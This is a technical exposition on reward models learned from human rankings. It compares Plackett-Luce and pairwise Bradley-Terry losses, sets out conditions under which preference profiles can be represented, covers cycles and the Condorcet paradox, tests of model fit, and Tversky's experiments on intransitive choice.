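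Splitting a ranking into pairs treats them as if the judge had made each comparison separately. In the example, the ranking A, B, C implies three wins with probabilities 3/5, 3/4 and 2/3. Their product is 0.30, while the ranking's probability under Plackett-Luce is 0.33. Over all six rankings, the products add up to 0.8. The remaining 0.2 is the probability of circular outcomes, which no ranking can produce. In these, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or all three results are reversed.

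Ouyang and colleagues split their rankings into pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because each response could appear in as many as eight separate updates. They then kept all the pairs from a prompt together and averaged their losses, which stopped the overfitting and improved accuracy on held-out data. This also took less computation, since the network had to process each response only once. Lambert points out that averaging also keeps prompts with more responses from dominating the loss. Without it, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

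#### How much does splitting lose?

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared the two methods mathematically. They assumed that judges follow Plackett-Luce exactly and that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, which amounts to training only the last layer of the network. Under these assumptions, both methods converge on the true weights, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n rankings. With enough data, the full likelihood is more precise. In simulations with four and nine responses per ranking and between 10 and 500 rankings, the full likelihood had the smaller error, and the gap was wider with nine responses. Their error bound for limited data is larger for the full likelihood, by a factor that grows with K², but they attribute this to a loose proof.

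The theorem does not give the size of the advantage in practice. One can work it out for K equally good responses, each with its own reward, by measuring how many separate comparisons of random pairs would be as informative as one ranking:

| Responses in the ranking | Pairs | Worth, full likelihood | Worth, split into pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

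The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses carry about as much information as 12 independent comparisons, whichever loss function the developer uses. Splitting a ranking into pairs loses 6% of the information with four responses and 12% with nine, so a developer who splits rankings of nine could compensate by collecting about 14% more of them.

What the judge is asked matters more. If the judge only names the best of nine equally good responses, the answer gives as much information as 1.8 pairwise comparisons. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, proved a related result for finding a nearly best option by asking one question after another. Asking for the winner of a larger group takes as many questions, up to a constant factor, as asking about pairs. Asking for the top m in order could cut the number by a factor of up to m.

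Long rankings are harder for people, though. Zhu and colleagues cite research on human memory, including a recommendation to rank no more than seven options at once, and Ouyang and colleagues had people rank up to nine. The figures above are based on the assumption that people read the ninth response as carefully as the first two.

More precise rewards do not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four options where a policy that picks the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however many comparisons the judges make. In their proof, they remedy this by penalizing options that the data cover poorly.

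#### When the judge does not pick best first

The advantage of the full likelihood depends on the judge following Plackett-Luce. Splitting rankings into pairs requires only that the pairwise win probabilities follow Bradley-Terry. With enough rankings from the worst-first judge above, splitting still recovers strengths of 3, 2 and 1, but the full likelihood predicts that A beats C 73% of the time, when the true figure is 75%.

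That error is small, but its cause matters more in long rankings. At the start of training, when all rewards are about equal, the full likelihood of a ranking of nine pushes the top response's reward up with a force of 0.89 and the bottom response's down with a force of 1.83. This happens because the top response takes part in only one choice, which it wins, while the bottom response loses eight, the later ones against few rivals. Splitting the ranking into pairs pushes the top and bottom responses equally hard.

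Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, helps to explain which responses suffer from this. Medical statisticians use the Cox proportional-hazards model to study how long patients survive. A patient's hazard is the rate of dying at a given moment among those still alive, and the model sets it to a baseline shared by all patients multiplied by a personal constant. Whenever a patient dies, the probability that it was this patient and not another survivor is that patient's constant divided by the sum of the constants of everyone still alive. Multiply these probabilities together and the result is the Plackett-Luce formula, with the order of deaths in place of the ranking. (An early event has to mean a high rank, although Nagpal's text describes larger values as better.)

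In the alarm-clock picture, this means the clocks can all speed up or slow down together without affecting the ranking, but the ratio between any two speeds must stay constant. A polarising response breaks that condition because its clock tends to ring either very early or very late. Nagpal warns that the model will misjudge preferences for such responses.

For example, suppose half the judges rank a blunt answer first and the other half rank it last, and all of them order two ordinary answers at random. Every pair is then split 50–50. The split loss gives all three answers the same reward, which correctly predicts every pair but doesn't show that the blunt answer never comes second. Under the full likelihood, a last place lowers an answer's fitted strength more than a first place raises it, so the blunt answer gets a strength of 0.78 against 1 for the others and is predicted to beat an ordinary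 one 44% of the time. A mixture of two Plackett-Luce models, one for each half of the judges, would fit far better, but with a single reward per answer, the split loss gives more accurate win probabilities.

### Results from training on rankings

Recent experiments show modest gains or none from the full likelihood. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) trained small open language models on rankings of five responses. They compared ordinary direct preference optimization on pairs with a version that used the Plackett-Luce likelihood, for the same number of training steps. They then ranked responses by the probabilities each trained model gave them and compared this ranking with the target using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the correlation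 rose from 0.03 before training to 0.100 with pairs and 0.113 with Plackett-Luce. For two other models, Plackett-Luce was ahead by about 0.005.

Other uses of the same rankings helped more. The best of Haldar and colleagues' objectives, which weight each response by its place in the ranking, reached 0.165 on the small Qwen model. They also had a language model compare the trained models' answers with the untrained originals'. Across four models, the Plackett-Luce version won between 49% and 69% of the time, and one of the new objectives won between 55% and 95%. A method from *Beyond Pairwise* that uses distances between rankings instead of softmax choices also beat Plackett-Luce on all four. Full rankings may well be useful even if Plackett-Luce is not the best way to use them.

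The rankings in this experiment came from a reward model rather than people. The researchers sorted the model's scores for the five responses and kept only rankings with clear gaps between neighbours. Rankings made this way reflect one score per response and have almost no noise, so the experiment cannot show how well either loss handles human inconsistency.

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) compared the two losses more closely in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*. A vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by how far the task had progressed in each. In matched runs, they trained the reward model either with the full likelihood or with pairs split from the rankings, and the robot then learned from that reward. The table gives the average success rate over five runs.

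| Task | Ranking size | Full likelihood | Split into pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 3 | 74% | 83% |
| | 4 | 86% | 84% |
| | 5 | 81% | 89% |
| Close a door | 3 | 40% | 44% |
| | 4 | 48% | 52% |
| | 5 | 54% | 47% |
| Press a button | 3 | 22% | 36% |
| | 4 | 41% | 45% |
| | 5 | 26% | 7% |

Splitting did better in six of the nine comparisons. The largest gap, on the button task with five images, favoured the full likelihood, but it was not statistically significant after Katkuri and colleagues corrected for nine tests (p = 0.405). Standard errors reached 22 percentage points. In theory, the full likelihood extracts about 9% more information from a ranking of five, a gain too small for an experiment this noisy to detect.

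More surprisingly, the longer rankings brought no consistent improvement over single pairs, although a ranking of five images should be more informative than five pairwise comparisons. With the same number of questions, each about only two images, the robot succeeded 89%, 39% and 38% of the time on the three tasks. Perhaps the vision-language model ranks five similar images less reliably than it compares two, or something other than the reward limited the robot. Katkuri and colleagues also report that Lee, Yi and Oh found that splitting rankings took less computation and worked better in practice than using the full likelihood.

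### What a ranking hides

Three separate comparisons among A, B and C have eight possible outcomes. Six correspond to rankings, and the other two are cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A judge with cyclic preferences who has to give a ranking must therefore misreport at least one of them. Splitting that ranking into pairs always produces three mutually consistent comparisons, even though the judge's preferences are cyclic.

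Some circles are noise, and others may reflect a stable preference. A judge who follows Bradley-Terry exactly and assigns three items strengths of 3, 2 and 1 will produce a circle 20% of the time when comparing each pair separately. Rankings cannot contain either kind of circle, so the absence of circles in a judge's rankings is no evidence that the judge's preferences are transitive. Katkuri and colleagues discarded any reply that was not a valid ranking, and Haldar and colleagues sorted by a single score, which rules out circles.

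Rankings can also lose information about near-ties. Ouyang and colleagues used a labelling interface that encouraged contractors to mark responses of similar quality as tied, but they dropped the ties before training. A single ranking without ties doesn't show whether the judge saw a wide gap between first and second place or struggled to order them.

Disagreement between judges can still produce a cycle. If one judge ranks A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each judge is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle that no set of Plackett-Luce strengths can reproduce.

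## Which preference profiles can the models represent exactly?

A majority cycle rules out an exact fit, and so do many milder departures from the model. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls a preference profile BT-embeddable if one set of Bradley-Terry rewards reproduces all its win probabilities exactly. Checking this takes a few multiplications. Plackett-Luce implies Bradley-Terry for every pair, so rankings whose pairwise win probabilities fail this check cannot follow Plackett-Luce, but passing it does not guarantee that they do.

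### The triple-product test

Take three options, multiply the win probabilities in one direction around the loop, and then multiply them in the other direction. The test is whether the two products are equal:

$$P(A \text{ over } B)\,P(B \text{ over } C)\,P(C \text{ over } A) = P(A \text{ over } C)\,P(C \text{ over } B)\,P(B \text{ over } A).$$

If every win probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, the profile is BT-embeddable if and only if this equation holds for every triple.

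One direction of the proof follows from writing each probability in terms of the strengths. The left side becomes p_A p_B p_C divided by (p_A + p_B)(p_B + p_C)(p_C + p_A), and the right side has the same numerator and denominator with the factors in a different order.

For the other direction, write L_ij for the log-odds of i over j. Dividing one product by the other and taking logarithms turns the equation into

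$$L_{AB} + L_{BC} + L_{CA} = 0.$$

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) calls the left side the cycle sum. We can number any option 1 and use it as a reference with a reward of 0. Every other option i then gets the reward r_i = L_i1, its log-odds against the reference. For any two other options i and j, the cycle sum of i, j and 1 is zero, so L_ij = L_i1 − L_j1 = r_i − r_j, which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

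The proof uses only the triples that contain the reference option, so there is no need to check the others. The test is a symmetric version of Good's condition that odds multiply along a chain.

Pukdee and colleagues state the condition in terms of the dataset. For a given prompt, let D(y, z) be the share of the dataset's comparisons in which response y beats response z. Their Proposition 4.2 is that Bradley-Terry can represent the preferences if and only if each response has a positive number h such that

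$$\frac{D(y, z)}{D(z, y)} = \frac{h(y)}{h(z)}.$$

Here h is the strength and its logarithm is the reward. The equation has to hold only for pairs that appear in the data. It can therefore always be satisfied when there is one pair of responses per prompt, or when the comparisons form a chain that never closes into a loop, as long as neither response in a pair always wins. If judges compare A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, but never A with C or B with D, there is no complete triple to check, but the odds must still multiply to 1 around the loop of four.

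Xiao and colleagues reach the same condition by asking how often a language model should give each response. In their Theorem 4.2, a "preference matching distribution" exists exactly when the profile is BT-embeddable. Their printed definition sets the ratio p_i : p_j equal to P(i over j), a single win probability, but their proof uses p_i/(p_i + p_j). The condition should therefore read

$$p_i : p_j = P(i \text{ over } j) : P(j \text{ over } i).$$

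If three in five judges prefer one of two responses, the model gives that response 60% of the time and the other 40%. With more than two responses, the probability p_i that the model gives response i is that response's Bradley-Terry strength, after the strengths are scaled to add up to 1.

All of this assumes that every response can have its own reward. A trained reward model computes rewards from its internal features, so it gives two responses with identical features the same reward and predicts a 50% win probability between them, whatever the judges prefer. A network can therefore fail to fit even a BT-embeddable profile.

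### Counting the free numbers

With n options, there are n(n − 1)/2 win probabilities to match but only n − 1 free rewards, because the reward of one reference option can be set to zero. The difference is (n − 1)(n − 2)/2, which is also the number of triples that contain the reference option. Each of those triples adds one equation that the win probabilities must satisfy.

| Options | Free rewards | Win probabilities | Equations to satisfy |
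|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 8 | 36 | 28 |
| 100 | 99 | 4,950 | 4,851 |

With three or more options, win probabilities picked at random have zero chance of forming a BT-embeddable profile. Real judges' preferences almost certainly don't form one either, so in practice it matters how far and in what way they deviate from the model.

### Five profiles

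Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The table shows what happens as A's win probability against C falls.

| P(A over C) | Product A over B, B over C, C over A | Product in the other direction | Strongest condition met | Could a mixture of strict rankings produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.845 | 0.076 | 0.076 | BT-embeddable | Yes |
| 0.80 | 0.098 | 0.072 | Strong stochastic transitivity | Yes |
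| 0.55 | 0.221 | 0.050 | Order-representable | Yes |
| 0.40 | 0.294 | 0.036 | None (majority cycle) | Yes, barely |
| 0.30 | 0.343 | 0.027 | None (majority cycle) | No |

Only the first profile is BT-embeddable. The odds are 7 to 3 at each step, so the odds of A over C must be 49 to 9, which gives a win probability of 49/58, or about 0.845.

At 0.80 the products differ, but the profile is still well behaved. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, set out three standard grades of transitivity. Each applies when i beats j at least half the time and j beats k at least half the time:

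- Strong stochastic transitivity: i beats k at least as often as the larger of those two win probabilities.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: i beats k at least as often as the smaller of the two.
- Weak stochastic transitivity: i beats k at least half the time.

The 0.80 profile is strongly transitive, because 0.80 is more than 0.70. A single score per option can still represent it if another curve replaces the logistic one. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, an S-shaped curve that passes through 0.70 at a difference of 1 and 0.80 at a difference of 2 fits the profile. Thurstone's normal curve would not fit either, since it requires 0.853 for A over C. With more options, strong transitivity no longer guarantees that one curve can fit every pair.

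Pooling judges can by itself produce a profile like this. In the earlier example of two groups that each fit Bradley-Terry perfectly, the pooled win probabilities of 69%, 69% and 74% are strongly transitive, but no Bradley-Terry model represents them exactly.

The table does not distinguish moderate from strong transitivity because both steps are 0.70, so the smaller step equals the larger. In the example of the draft with the corrected typo, the two steps were 95% and 50%, and the corrected draft beat the unrelated response 51% of the time. That is above the smaller step but far below the larger, so the profile is moderately but not strongly transitive.

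If A beats C 55% of the time, A still wins more often than not, but less often than it beats B. No curve that rises with the score difference can fit this, because when A scores above B and B above C, the difference between A and C is the largest of the three, so the curve must give A at least a 70% chance against C. The profile is only order-representable, meaning that some scores put the majority's choice higher in every pair, without having to match the exact probabilities. Scores of 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C do that here. The example of the response with the false date is also only order-representable, since A beat B 70% of the time and B beat C 80%, but A beat C only 60%.

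Games have the same problem. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, proved that Elo ratings fail to extract the transitive part of some elementary transitive games. They proposed a ranking system that does extract it, and it predicted the results of real games significantly better than Elo. A game is transitive but not additive if, for example, the stronger player always wins 70% of the time, however large the gap in skill. The players have a clear order, but if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, the log-odds of A beating C are not the sum of the log-odds of A beating B and of B beating C.

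When A beats C with probability 0.40, the majority preferences form a cycle. A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70%, and C beats A 60%. No scores can put the majority's choice higher in all three pairs, because A would have to score above B, B above C and C above A. The cycle can arise even when every judge is consistent, for example if 40% of the judges rank the options A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 30% rank them C, A, B.

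At 0.30 that explanation is no longer available. A strict ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Averaged over any mixture of strict rankings, the three win probabilities therefore add up to at most 2. They add up to exactly 2 in the 0.40 profile and to 2.1 in the 0.30 profile. The same limit has an equivalent form, the triangle inequality:

$$P(i \text{ over } k) \le P(i \text{ over } j) + P(j \text{ over } k).$$

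In the 0.30 profile, C beats A 70% of the time, which is more than the 30% for C over B plus the 30% for B over A. This violates a triangle inequality. If the same judges answered all three questions, at least one in ten must have preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. For up to five options, the triangle inequalities are necessary and sufficient for some mixture of strict rankings to produce the profile. For six or more, further conditions must also hold.

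A violation of the triangle inequality is strong evidence that some judges' preferences are inconsistent, but careless answers can also cause one. Suppose every judge ranks the options A, B, C, but 10% pick C over A by mistake, and nobody makes a mistake on the other two pairs. The probabilities of picking A over B, B over C and C over A then add up to 1 + 1 + 0.1, again 2.1. Mistakes that are equally common on all three pairs can't cause a violation, because they pull each probability towards 50% and the sum towards 1.5.

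Order-representability also doesn't imply the triangle inequality. If A beats B 95% of the time, B beats C 95% and A beats C 55%, scores of 3, 2 and 1 match every majority. But the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A add up to 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.45 = 2.35, so no mixture of strict rankings could produce them. Moderate transitivity keeps this sum from exceeding 2, because it makes the probability that A beats C at least as large as the smaller of the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats C.

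### The Condorcet paradox

The earlier cycle among three consistent judges is known as the Condorcet paradox, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in the eighteenth century. With voters as the judges, it looks like this:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three voters back each step of the cycle, so each step has a win probability of 2/3. The product of the win probabilities is 8/27 in one direction around the cycle and 1/27 in the other. Dong and colleagues give the sum of the log-odds around the cycle as 3 log 2, or about 2.08, but the Bradley-Terry model requires it to be 0. The three win probabilities add up to 2, the most that strict rankings allow. Therefore, if a cycle of three options comes only from voters with consistent rankings, at least one step has a majority of two thirds or less.

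When no pair is exactly tied, a set of scores can put the majority's choice higher in every pair if and only if there is no majority cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove this in Theorem 2.1 of *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*.

Scores cannot represent a cycle, because an option's score would have to be higher than itself. If there is no cycle, some option must be unbeaten. Otherwise one could start anywhere and keep moving to an option that beats the current one until an option came up twice, which would complete a cycle. The options can therefore be ranked by listing an unbeaten one first, removing it, and repeating with the rest. Any scores that decrease down this list give the preferred option in each pair the higher score.

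Liu and colleagues also show that checking triples is enough to detect any cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Repeating this argument reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

When there are exact ties, checking only for cycles of three can miss a longer cycle. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, but A ties with C and B ties with D, the cycle of four contains no cycle of three. A profile with ties can also violate weak transitivity and still be order-representable. For example, Okahara and colleagues count a profile as intransitive if A ties with B, B beats C and C beats A. Scores that rank B first, C second and A third still match both majorities, and the tie between A and B has no majority to match.

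Liu and colleagues describe their theorem as a condition for a reward model to represent human preferences. This could easily mislead, because they chose the weakest possible meaning of "represent" so that their negative result would cover as many models as possible. No scoring rule, including Bradley-Terry, can represent a majority cycle, but the absence of a cycle shows only that suitable scores exist. By their definition, scores of 3, 2 and 1 represent the profile with 0.55, although Bradley-Terry needs 0.845. Even when scores in the right order exist, fitting Bradley-Terry may not find them.

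### Splitting the log-odds into two parts

The conditions so far sort profiles into classes. The size of the departure from Bradley-Terry is also measurable, because any set of log-odds splits into a part that comes from scores and a part that runs in circles. When every pair has a win probability strictly between 0 and 1, the split takes two steps. First, give each option its average log-odds over all n options, counting 0 for the option against itself:

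$$s_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j} L_{ij}.$$

The score part of the log-odds for i over j is then s_i − s_j, and the circular part is the remainder, L_ij − (s_i − s_j). The score part sums to zero around every loop, so it is exactly the part that Bradley-Terry can represent. For each option, the circular part sums to zero over all its rivals, so any gains against some rivals are offset by losses against others.

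Okahara and colleagues take this split from combinatorial Hodge theory, which separates flows on a network into a gradient and a curl. The split is unique, and the two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add to the sum of squares of the original log-odds. The score part has n − 1 free parameters. The circular part has (n − 1)(n − 2)/2, which is also the number of equations a BT-embeddable profile must satisfy.

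With three options, the circular part is simply a third of the cycle sum on each step. For the five profiles:

| P(A over C) | Score of A minus score of B | Circular part of each step | Circular share of the sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.845 | 0.85 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 1% |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 92% |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.85 | 100% |

The profile with 0.55 has no majority cycle even though half of its sum of squares is circular, so a large circular part doesn't prove that there is a majority cycle. The circular part produces a cycle only when it is larger than the difference in scores on every pair where the two have opposite signs. In the 0.55 profile, A's score is 0.70 above C's, so the circular part of 0.50 in C's favour doesn't reverse the majority for A. In the 0.40 profile, the difference in scores is only 0.29, so the circular part of 0.70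 reverses the majority.

The Condorcet paradox is purely circular. All three scores are zero, and each step has a circular part of log 2, or 0.69.

This split describes the profile, but Okahara and colleagues warn that fitting Bradley-Terry to wins and losses doesn't generally recover the score part, because the fit matches probabilities rather than log-odds.

### Unanimous and nearly unanimous preferences

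No finite rewards fit a unanimous preference exactly, so Bradley-Terry can only approach such a profile. If one judge always ranks A above B above C, rewards spaced 4.6 apart give A a 99% chance of beating B, and B the same chance of beating C. A spacing of 6.9 raises both chances to 99.9%.

Unanimity about one pair also restricts the preferences the models can represent for other pairs. Suppose everyone prefers A to B, and 70% prefer B to C. A's reward must then be infinitely far above B's, while B's is a finite distance above C's, so the model must predict that everyone prefers A to C. If 10% of judges prefer C to A, no rewards can fit the profile, even in the limit.

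Nearly unanimous preferences cause a different problem. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) examines how much the third win probability among three responses changes when one of the other two changes slightly. In its example, a poor response C loses to A 99% of the time and to B 98% of the time. The odds are 99 to 1 for A over C and 49 to 1 for B over C, so the model implies odds of 99 to 49 for A over B, or 67%.

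Now suppose that two reward models each learn the 99% figure with an error of about one percentage point, one as 99.99% and the other as 98.01%. The first implies that A beats B 99.5% of the time, and the second implies 50%. (The paper prints 96% for the first model, but its formula gives 99.5%.)

The rate of change explains why. If P(C over B) stays fixed, then

$$\frac{\partial P(A \text{ over } B)}{\partial P(A \text{ over } C)} = \frac{P(A \text{ over } B)\,P(B \text{ over } A)}{P(A \text{ over } C)\,P(C \text{ over } A)}.$$

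As A's win probability against C approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero. In the example the ratio is about 22, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in the 99% figure shifts the implied 67% by about 2.2 points. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that any smooth rising curve used in place of the logistic one has the same sensitivity, so switching to Thurstone's model would not remove it.

This sensitivity is confined to lopsided pairs. If the two known win probabilities are picked at random between 0 and 1, Xu and Kankanhalli's formula for the size of the sensitive region implies that a small change in one produces a change at least twice as large in the third about 7% of the time, and at least ten times as large only 0.3% of the time. But lopsided pairs are common in datasets that compare good responses with deliberately bad ones. Those comparisons establish that A and B are both much better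 than C, but they are a poor way to find out which of A and B is better, because a hundred labels can hardly distinguish a win probability of 99% from one of 99.99%. Comparing A directly with B avoids the problem.

### Dividing the judges into groups

Several sets of rewards might represent a profile that one set cannot. Xiao and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.6) that the judges in any profile of complete rankings can be divided into groups so that each group's preferences are BT-embeddable. They do this by putting each judge in a separate group. Even with one judge per group, the result relies on the limit in the previous section, because a single strict ranking needs infinite gaps between rewards.

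The theorem therefore guarantees very little by itself. A developer would want to know how few groups are enough, and the Condorcet paradox needs three. Xiao and colleagues introduce their idea by splitting the three voters into two groups, voter 1 alone and voters 2 and 3 together. The second group has no majority cycle, but its preferences are still not BT-embeddable. Voters 2 and 3 split evenly on A against B and on B against C, so a BT model would have to give A, B and C equal rewards, but both voters prefer C to A. Any other pair of the three voters has the same problem.

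Xiao and colleagues use the groups to decide how often a language model should give each response. They find each group's preference matching distribution and average these distributions, weighting each group by its size. With one judge per group, a response's probability is the share of judges who rank it first.

According to their Theorem 4.7, every valid division into groups gives the same average. The following 60 judges are a counterexample:

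| Ranking | Judges |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 16 |
| A, C, B | 14 |
| B, A, C | 15 |
| B, C, A | 9 |
| C, A, B | 6 |
| C, B, A | 0 |

The 60 judges' rankings are those from the earlier example, in which Bradley-Terry fits every pair but Plackett-Luce fails. A beats B for 36 judges, A beats C for 45, and B beats C for 40. Strengths of 3, 2 and 1 reproduce all three figures, so the judges form a single BT-embeddable group with probabilities of 50%, 33% and 17%. Dividing them into 60 groups of one instead gives each response its share of first places, which is 50%, 40% and 10%. The two answers agree if every group's rankings follow Plackett-Luce, because a response's share of first places then equals its share of the total strength, but pairwise fit alone doesn't guarantee this.

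### Testing the model on data

Observed win shares differ from the true win probabilities because of sampling error, so they can fail the triple-product test even when the judges follow Bradley-Terry perfectly. Checking whether the mismatch is larger than chance would produce requires a statistical test.

For three options, the cycle sum gives a simple test. If judges compare each pair k times, independently, the observed cycle sum has a standard error of roughly

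$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\left(\frac{1}{p_1(1-p_1)} + \frac{1}{p_2(1-p_2)} + \frac{1}{p_3(1-p_3)}\right)},$$

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three win probabilities. At the usual 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting the misfit takes about 25 comparisons of each pair for the profile with 0.40 and about 50 for the one with 0.55. For the profile with 0.80 it takes about 1,300. Strongly transitive departures from Bradley-Terry are therefore easy to miss. They are also smaller, and a developer may not mind missing them.

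With more options, the classical approach is to fit the model, compare the predicted and observed win counts, and judge the total discrepancy by a chi-squared distribution. If every pair appears in the data, this distribution has (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 degrees of freedom, one for each equation in the triple-product test. The approximation is reliable only when each pair has been compared many times.

Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, developed a test of whether comparison data fit a Bradley-Terry model. It works with few comparisons per pair if there are many options. They measure the distance between the win probabilities and the nearest Bradley-Terry model. When judges compare every pair of n options k times, the smallest distance the test reliably detects is proportional to 1/√(nk). They prove that no other test can improve on this rate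 by more than a constant factor. Because the constant is hard to work out in advance, they suggest using random permutations of the data to set the threshold for significance.

At this rate, the test is much easier for a contest between language models than for a typical reward dataset. Chatbot Arena's 1.7 million comparisons of about 130 models would give roughly 200 per pair if spread evenly, so 1/√(nk) would be about 0.006. For nine responses to one prompt, with each pair compared once, it is 0.33, more than 50 times as large. If those 36 comparisons come from a single judge's ranking, the test does not apply, because they aren't independent and cannot contain a cycle. The test also can't be used when each prompt has only two responses.

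A test like this can also reject the model for reasons unrelated to cycles. Makur and Singh treat "i against j" and "j against i" as different contests, as in sports where the home team has an advantage. The basic Bradley-Terry model cannot represent that advantage. Judges who favour whichever response they see first would cause the same kind of misfit. Randomising the order of the responses and ignoring the order in the analysis removes this effect from the average.

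Almost no real group of judges fits Bradley-Terry exactly, so any test will reject the model given enough data. Okahara and colleagues offer a more informative model, which estimates the score part and the circular part together, with a prior that shrinks the circular part towards zero unless the data support it. It then gives the probability that the true win probabilities are strongly, moderately or weakly transitive. They have applied it to records of dominance contests between animals. For human judges, it would distinguish profiles like the one with 0.80, which a different curve might fit, from profiles like the one with 0.40, which no single score can fit.

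## Are people's comparisons really intransitive?

Comparisons can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, for three reasons. A judge with consistent preferences may make a mistake on one of the choices. A judge may really have cyclic preferences. Or several judges may each have a consistent ranking but disagree with one another, so that the majority's preferences form a cycle, as in the Condorcet paradox. Bradley-Terry allows for mistakes, but it cannot represent a stable cycle in one person's preferences or a majority's. A raw count of cycles includes all three kinds, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how many cycles noise alone would produce.

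### Cycles from noise alone

If a judge decides every comparison by coin flip, the three pairs among A, B and C have eight equally likely sets of results. Two of these are cycles, so on average 25% of triples will be intransitive.

A judge who follows Bradley-Terry exactly and gives A, B and C rewards of 1, 0 and −1 picks A over B 73.1% of the time, B over C 73.1% and C over A 11.9%. All three choices occur together, forming a cycle, 6.4% of the time. The opposite cycle, with B over A, C over B and A over C, has probability 0.269 × 0.269 × 0.881, which is also 6.4%. In total, about 13% of triples are cyclic, even though the judge has a well-defined reward for each option.

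| Gap between neighbouring rewards | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 21% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 2.8% |
| 3 | 0.4% |

For every Bradley-Terry judge, cycles are equally common in both directions, because the triple-product test requires it. If the comparisons are independent, a clear excess of cycles in one direction is therefore evidence against the model, though a single cycle is not. Such an excess is not by itself evidence of a majority cycle. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and A beats C 55%, cycles appear 22% of the time in one direction and 5% in the other, but the majorities still rank A first, B second and C third.

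The direction of a cycle is meaningful only when judges compare the same three options many times. In a dataset with thousands of prompts and one label per pair, the names A, B and C are arbitrary, so one can measure only the overall rate of cycles. Under Bradley-Terry that rate can't exceed 25% in expectation, so a higher rate is evidence against the model, while a lower one is hard to interpret. We can roughly estimate the rate to expect from people using Ouyang and colleagues' contractors, who agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Three responses with evenly spaced rewards give that average agreement if neighbouring rewards are about 1.3 apart, and Bradley-Terry judges would then produce cycles in about 9% of triples.

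### Tversky's gambles

The classic evidence that one person can have circular preferences comes from Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky wanted to know whether he could produce reliable cycles, and under what conditions, not whether people are usually intransitive.

Tversky suggested that people sometimes ignore small differences. Suppose a judge picks the answer with fewer errors if the difference is at least two, and otherwise picks the clearer answer. Answer A has three errors and is very clear, B has two and is fairly clear, and C has one and is muddled. The judge picks A over B and B over C for clarity, but C over A for accuracy. Tversky called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder.

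In his first experiment the options were five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw each prize as a number but each chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in the chances hard to see. Tversky expected people to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize, and between a and e by the chance. He screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight compared every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to keep them from remembering their earlier choices.

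One participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the predicted direction, and Tversky's test rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five of them. Random choices would have produced violations equally often in both directions. Another participant described the rule almost exactly as Tversky had imagined it. When asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, he said, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

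The effect depended on how far apart the gambles were. Tversky gave 36 more students the screening test with three sets of gambles. Thirteen passed with the original set, six when the chances of winning were further apart, and eight when the prizes were closer together. Someone answering by coin flip would pass 16% of the time, or about six times in 36, so chance could account for all or nearly all of the passes in the two altered sets.

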